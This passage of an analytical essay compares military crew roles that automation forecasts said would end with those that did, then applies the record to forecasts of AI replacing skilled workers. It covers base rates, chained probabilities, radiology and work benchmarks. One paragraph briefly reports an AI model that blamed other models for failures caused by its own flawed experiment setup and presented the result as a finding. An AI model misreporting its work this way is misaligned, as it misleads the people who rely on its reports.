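| Soviet tank loader | Good enough | No | No | Smaller tank | Ended in new designs |
| American tank loader | Partly | Yes, until recently | No | Smaller tank | Survives; removal planned |
| Japanese attack and scout crews | Partly | No | Yes | Fewer personnel | Removal planned |
| American scout helicopter crews | Partly | Not in a new aircraft | Yes | Cost of a new helicopter | Reduced but not ended |

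Accountability does worst at explaining why whole roles survived or disappeared. The American loader's role survived even though loaders never decided to use force, while the gunner's role disappeared even though gunners did make that decision.

The reliability explanation holds only in a weaker form, because how reliable a machine must be also depends on how much money or space it saves. The Air Force could accept a radio that failed on one long flight in ten, and Foster could accept worse photographs at half the price.

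Service identity seems to explain which people stay better than it explains how many. The B-21 decision fits this, as does the contrast between the Army's enlisted drone operators and the Air Force's officers. The shrinking of bomber crews gives some support to the view that the forecasts were early, but the end of the gunner depended on a change in the threat, and the end of the laboratory depended on a budget crisis. Someone waiting for better machines would not have predicted either date.

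Cost matters in nearly every case, but it doesn't explain the outcome by itself. A shortage of money can also eliminate the machine instead of the human, as it nearly did when the Pentagon tried to retire the uncrewed Global Hawk and keep the piloted U-2. In Ukraine, a shortage of soldiers, not money, pushed units towards robots. In all four roles that ended, somebody badly needed to save money or space, and the leftover tasks were ones that other people could absorb or the service could give up. Having a machine that could do the main task was not enough to end a role, and it was not why the gunner's role ended.

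Eight cases provide only limited support for that conclusion. They can refute a claim such as "a service can always protect a role it wants", because that takes only one counterexample, but they can't show how much each obstacle contributes. Four obstacles that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and eight cases cover at most half of them. The cases also overlap, since three involve American bombers, and they were chosen because something interesting happened in them.

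The same caution applies to the idea that narrow roles, with few tasks left over, end first. The radio operator, the gunner and the two loaders had fairly narrow roles, and three of those four ended. Of the four broader roles, only the laboratory crew's ended. If breadth made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong 24 per cent of the time. If the gunner's role counts as broad because of the work with the rear radar, the pattern almost disappears.

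Cause and effect may also run the other way. The navigator's role narrowed once machines could navigate, and the Air Force then widened it. A service may give new tasks to the people it wants to keep, so a role may stay narrow partly because nobody senior is defending it.

The M1E3 should provide some better evidence. If the Army fields it with a crew of three and adds no mechanics or guards to its tank units, the loader's tasks besides loading were less important than supporters of the fourth crew member believed. If it does add them, soldiers outside the tank crew will be doing much of the loader's work.

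## What the record implies for forecasts that AI will replace skilled workers

Whether an army can do without a tank loader may depend on guard duty and track repairs, and most skilled civilian jobs also include tasks beyond the main one. An accountant prepares accounts, but also calms clients, chases missing receipts and signs the result. People can draw two opposite lessons from the military record about whether AI will replace such workers.

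The record gives one reason to discount forecasts that AI will replace skilled workers. For eighty years, well-informed people predicted that machines would soon take over from pilots and soldiers, but most of the roles survived. Anyone who now predicts that AI will replace accountants should therefore start from how often such forecasts came true. Earlier forecasters also had impressive new machines, so a new one today is not much of a reason to depart from that rate.

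The other side thinks the military record doesn't apply to general AI, meaning systems that can attempt almost any intellectual task. Each military machine did one job. The self-tuning radio could not navigate, and a mechanical loader can't stand guard, so people stayed employed by moving to tasks the machine couldn't do. If AI can do those tasks as well, workers will have no other tasks to move to.

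Recent evidence supports part of this argument. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI masters a few tasks at a time or improves at nearly everything together. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. The study found broad improvement. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent to over 70 per cent. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

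That would still leave gaps, because the standard was "minimally sufficient quality" and the study covered only text tasks that a language model could attempt. Suppose a job involves twenty such tasks a week and failures are independent. If AI succeeded at 88 per cent of tasks, it would complete 8 per cent of weeks without a failure. At 97 per cent, it would complete 54 per cent of them. People make mistakes too, so an employer might accept this, but someone would have to find the failures. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group that ran the study, discusses the order of events in Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026).

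It is useful to ask which of the obstacles that kept soldiers in their roles also exist in an office or a hospital. Broad comparisons are less useful because any new case resembles the old ones in some ways and differs in others, so either side can choose the comparisons that support its view.

### What carries over to civilian work

Legal liability is also a reason to keep humans in skilled civilian work. If software misses a tumour, the patient will sue somebody, and hospitals prefer to have a licensed doctor's name on the report. As with the law of war, this does more to keep a human responsible than to preserve the number of jobs, because one doctor could sign many reports.

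Skilled civilian jobs also bundle tasks together, and procurement also slows adoption, though less than in the military. A hospital buys software through committees and has to connect it to old record systems. But an office worker can start using a chatbot without anyone writing a requirement, so AI can take over some tasks before the employer has decided anything.

An insurer's software doesn't face an armed enemy as a military drone does, although fraudsters and hackers will try to fool it. The insurer can also test it far more thoroughly than an air force can test a drone. A drone that completes twenty perfect test flights could still have a failure rate of 14 per cent. If an insurer ran its software on 10,000 old claims and found no mistakes, the failure rate would very probably be below 0.03 per cent. This estimate holds only if someone knows the right answers to the old claims and next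 year's claims resemble them.

Most skilled workers also face little physical danger, which makes replacing them less likely. Ukrainian units accepted robots that often failed because the alternative was to send a person under fire. An insurer whose staff work at desks doesn't have that reason to tolerate failures. Businesses do, however, face steadier pressure to cut costs, because a company can lose customers to a cheaper rival within a year, while an air force can go decades without a war that exposes an outdated arrangement.

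### A base rate from very few cases

Seven of the ten famous statements since 1945 have a result, and the role did not end in any of the seven. That would make the base rate zero, but few people would bet everything they own on the eighth case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a correction, now known as the rule of succession:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every possible success rate is equally likely. After no successes in seven cases, it gives the next case a 1/9 chance of success, or 11 per cent.

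The sample is biased towards failures because these are famous statements. Adding the four roles that did end (the orbiting laboratory's crew, the bomber radio operator, the B-52 gunner and the Soviet tank loader) would raise the estimate to 5/13, or 38 per cent. But that would bias it towards successes, because those four come from a comparison of eight roles, and the other four have not ended. Including all eight gives 29 per cent.

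The cases also depend on each other. Congress set both of its goals in one law, Sandys made both of his forecasts in one White Paper, and Flade was counting on much the same uncrewed aircraft as Congress. If the seven statements provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the estimate rises from 11 to 17 per cent, because a smaller record is weaker evidence against the forecasts.

| Cases counted | Role ended | Total cases | Estimate |
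|---|---|---|---|
| The seven statements | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| The same statements, treated as four independent cases | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The seven statements and all eight compared roles | 4 | 15 | 29% |
| The seven statements and the four roles that ended | 4 | 11 | 38% |

These counts are all illustrative, because Westmoreland and Congress never predicted the end of a role and the four endings are not forecasts. The figures also don't specify a time period, even though a role is far more likely to end within fifty years than within five. They are too rough to distinguish a 15 per cent chance from a 30 per cent chance, but they make it hard to justify putting the chance that a particular skilled role will end at 90 per cent or at 1 per cent.

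The base rate also applies only to forecasts that a role will end. For forecasts that AI will be able to do a task, records like Kott and Perconti's, in which about three-quarters of the predicted machines appeared, are more relevant.

### Five steps to the end of a role

A forecaster can also ignore the old cases and work through what would have to happen. For example, a forecast that AI will end the role of insurance claims assessor within ten years might depend on five steps. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming that all the steps above it have happened.

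| Step | Ordinary conditions | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the main task in a trial | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| It is reliable in everyday use | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Insurers buy it and reorganise around it | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Regulators and courts permit it | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| No leftover task still needs an assessor | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **All five** | **15%** | **48%** |

Under ordinary conditions, the chance that all five steps happen is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, even though each step has at least an even chance. The second column shows the chances under pressure like Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, perhaps from a price war that threatens to bankrupt any insurer that keeps its assessors. Each step is then more likely, and the chance of all five rises to 48 per cent. If the chance of such pressure is 30 per cent, the overall figure is 0.3 × 48 + 0.7 × 15, or about 25 per cent.

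If general AI could do every leftover task but changed nothing else, the probability of the last step in the table would rise to 1 and the ordinary figure would double to 30 per cent. The argument about leftover tasks supports a much higher figure only if general AI also makes the earlier steps more likely. It probably would, because software that can handle unusual claims is more reliable and more worth buying.

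Critics of this method object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost any estimate too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later chances should have been higher.

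People also hesitate to assign 0.99 to a nearly certain step, so splitting a forecast into more steps lowers the result. Adding five harmless-looking steps at 0.9 each would cut the 15 per cent to 9. A role can also end by a route that isn't in the chain, as the B-52 gunner's did without a machine taking over.

These are good objections to careless multiplication, but a forecaster can deal with most of them. Treating strong pressure as a separate case accounts for the steps' tendency to succeed together. Averaging the two columns for each step before multiplying would give 22 per cent instead of 25. Including a 5 per cent chance that the role ends for an unrelated reason would raise the estimate from 25 to about 29 per cent. The forecaster should also guess the total directly before multiplying, and look for the mistake if the two answers are far apart.

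Leaving out the steps is also risky. Flade gave a plausible account of an aircraft that could outfly a crewed fighter, but for the forecast to come true, the Air Force also had to finish the aircraft, buy it and trust it in a war. Two people who disagree about whether AI will replace claims assessors can use the table to find out whether their disagreement is about the software, the insurers or the law.

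### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that such networks would do better than the doctors who interpret medical scans within five years, but added that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which had been quick to adopt AI, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55 per cent more than in 2016. The US government expects the number of radiologists to grow by about 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

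By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, and in a 2024 survey about 48 per cent of European radiologists said they used AI, compared with 20 per cent in 2018. The forecast therefore reached the second outcome level, machine fielded. It also reached part of the third, since software now does some of the measuring and sorting of scans, but the number of radiologists went up.

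AI has not replaced radiologists, in large part because interpreting images is only part of their job. A study of Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time on it. They also perform procedures, supervise scans, teach, and discuss cases with other doctors. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, the work per scan would fall by 18 per cent, and hospitals would need just 22 per cent more scans to keep the same radiologists busy. Demand for scans has grown steadily as populations have aged.

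The website AI Forecast Ledger, which scores well-known predictions, marks Hinton's as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, Bolt treats this admission as evidence that AI makes workers more productive without eliminating jobs.

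One profession is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and radiology is not a very good test of general AI. Most of the approved tools look for one kind of problem in one kind of scan, much as the self-tuning radio did one task in a bomber, so they belong in the old reference class. A system that could read any scan, question the patient and write to the surgeon would be a different case, though hospitals would still have to decide who signs the report.

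Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice in 2016, they would have had roughly a thousand fewer new radiologists a year since 2021.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the last eighteen months, so Hinton's mistake does not show that people always overestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also expected too little.

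Todd, a writer on AI, was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts were still too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. He expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

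Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen months. General Westmoreland's forecast was much further off.

Todd mostly scored test results and revenue, which forecasters underestimated. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. That one predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the ledger's four failures are mostly sweeping claims about people's work or about AI surpassing people altogether. They include predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

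Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment by now. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve were therefore about right on jobs. The military record shows the same division. It would be unwise to rely on this pattern for long, because eighteen months is a short time for companies to reorganise. Some effect may already be visible. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of firms saying AI had cost jobs over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share saying it had added them, although most firms had adopted AI to raise productivity.

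A forecaster who takes Todd's results seriously should assign a higher probability to the first step in the chain, that AI can do the main task, and probably to the second. The results are weaker evidence about buying, permission and leftover tasks.

### Trying to automate a real workplace

High test scores would matter more for jobs if the tests resembled jobs. Researchers have tried to close that gap. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 had already drawn level with industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.)

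In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine GDPval and two similar tests, whose tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In a real job, someone first has to work out what the task is, find the right files and notice if a recent decision has changed the answer. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these tests would not imply that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

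One of those tests, the Remote Labor Index, at least sets a demanding standard. It consists of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. When the test came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, but it still failed on about five projects out of six.

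Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Its researchers graded the output by the standard they apply to colleagues, so a score of 100 per cent would mean they could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 per cent in October 2026. The researchers call this "still a failed task", because an employee who submitted such work would have to redo it.

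GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them such short responses that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models, when the cause was a mistake in its own setup, and a manager who didn't check the details might have believed it.

The models improved quickly. In a follow-up three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness matters a lot for replacement, because the task left to people in many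 offices is judging whether the work is good.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work, but nobody's role ended as a result.

AI can still reduce the amount of work when it fails at a task. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a report, but needs only one hour to check an AI draft and three to repair it. An employer that needs a fixed number of reports could then manage with half as many analysts, even if no AI draft ever met the standard. Epoch AI's results are therefore better evidence against AI eliminating roles than against it reducing headcount.

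Similar caution applies to Mollick's judgment, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, points out that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a forecast depends on whether it concerns tasks or jobs. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A year earlier, those dates had been 2060 and 2164.

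This result is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. But in both questions, Grace and colleagues had told people to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Perhaps people think of something neat when they read "task", like translating a page, but think of everything a nurse or a plumber does in a week when they read "occupation".

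AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling the survey answers and quoting a range. It gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This 55-year range reflects the uncertainty better than either date alone, but it is too wide to help anyone choose a career.

The newest wave of the survey, from December 2024, shows that researchers can expect a single achievement far too late. According to Todd, the median estimate among more than 1,000 participants was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematics problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven famous problems with a $1 million prize for each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. It would be reasonable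 to move the date for tasks much closer. It is less clear how far to move the date for occupations, since mathematicians still have their jobs.

Other experts have made more modest near-term forecasts. The median panellist in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. AI assisting a worker for an hour is a much weaker outcome than AI replacing that worker.

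Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they also have a stake in it, and many of them do the kind of computer work that AI does best. Even if they are right, the number of jobs may not fall. If AI did 80 per cent of a ten-person team's work, the employer could keep two people and produce the same amount, or keep all ten and produce five times as much.

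*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how such gains might affect employment. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That would be a social disaster, but more than four in five cognitive workers would still be in work, though many would have had to change occupation.

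### Rules for wording, scoring and updating

The forecast "AI will soon replace accountants" is too vague to test usefully. A better version would be, "By the end of 2031, official statistics will show at least 30 per cent fewer accountants in the United States than in 2025, and I give this a 25 per cent chance." The following rules would make most such forecasts easier to use.

1. Name the role, the country, the date and the source of the figures. Say how to treat other causes, because a recession or a move of jobs abroad could also remove 30 per cent of the accountants.

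2. Give a separate probability for each outcome level. A forecaster might put the chance that AI can do an accountant's main task in a trial at 95 per cent, the chance of a large cut in headcount at 25 per cent, and the chance that the role ends at 3 per cent. Readers can't then mistake confidence about the machine for confidence about the job.

3. State the conditions, and give a range. In a survey that InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes, economists gave one forecast for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress. If progress is rapid, their median forecast is that 55 per cent of American adults will be in the labour force in 2050, with a range of 45.5 to 61, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025. Such forecasts are hard to check, because only one of the conditions will occur. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that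 AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions as a challenge they have yet to meet.

4. Record forecasts before anyone knows the results, and score all of them.

5. Penalise misplaced confidence. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one role in ten ends. Someone who gave each role a 90 per cent chance of ending scores 0.73 on average, while someone who said 10 per cent scores 0.09. A sceptic who said 0 per cent every time scores 0.10, slightly worse than the person who allowed for the exception.

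6. Measure how late a forecast is, as well as whether it failed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored their own detailed scenario this way and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75. At 65 per cent, an event they expected after 24 months would take 37. A forecaster who publishes such a figure can't quietly turn "soon" into "eventually".

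7. Before changing a probability, ask how likely the new evidence would be if the forecast were wrong. Suppose the chance that a role will end is 25 per cent. AI then passes a difficult professional exam, which had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the role is going to end and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The estimate should rise only to 33 per cent. If instead several large employers stop hiring for the role, and the chances of that were 30 and 5 per cent, it should rise to 67. Evidence about hiring deserves more weight than another test score because it is much rarer when a role is going to survive.

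8. Write down in advance what would lower the estimate, and by when. For accountants, it might be that employers are still hiring as many trainees in 2029 although AI has met the professional standard for two years.

9. Don't confuse a forecast with a decision. A student choosing a career can act on a 25 per cent chance that a role will shrink, perhaps by learning skills that other jobs need too. A government that closes the training schools needs to be much surer, just like one that cuts its army in advance.
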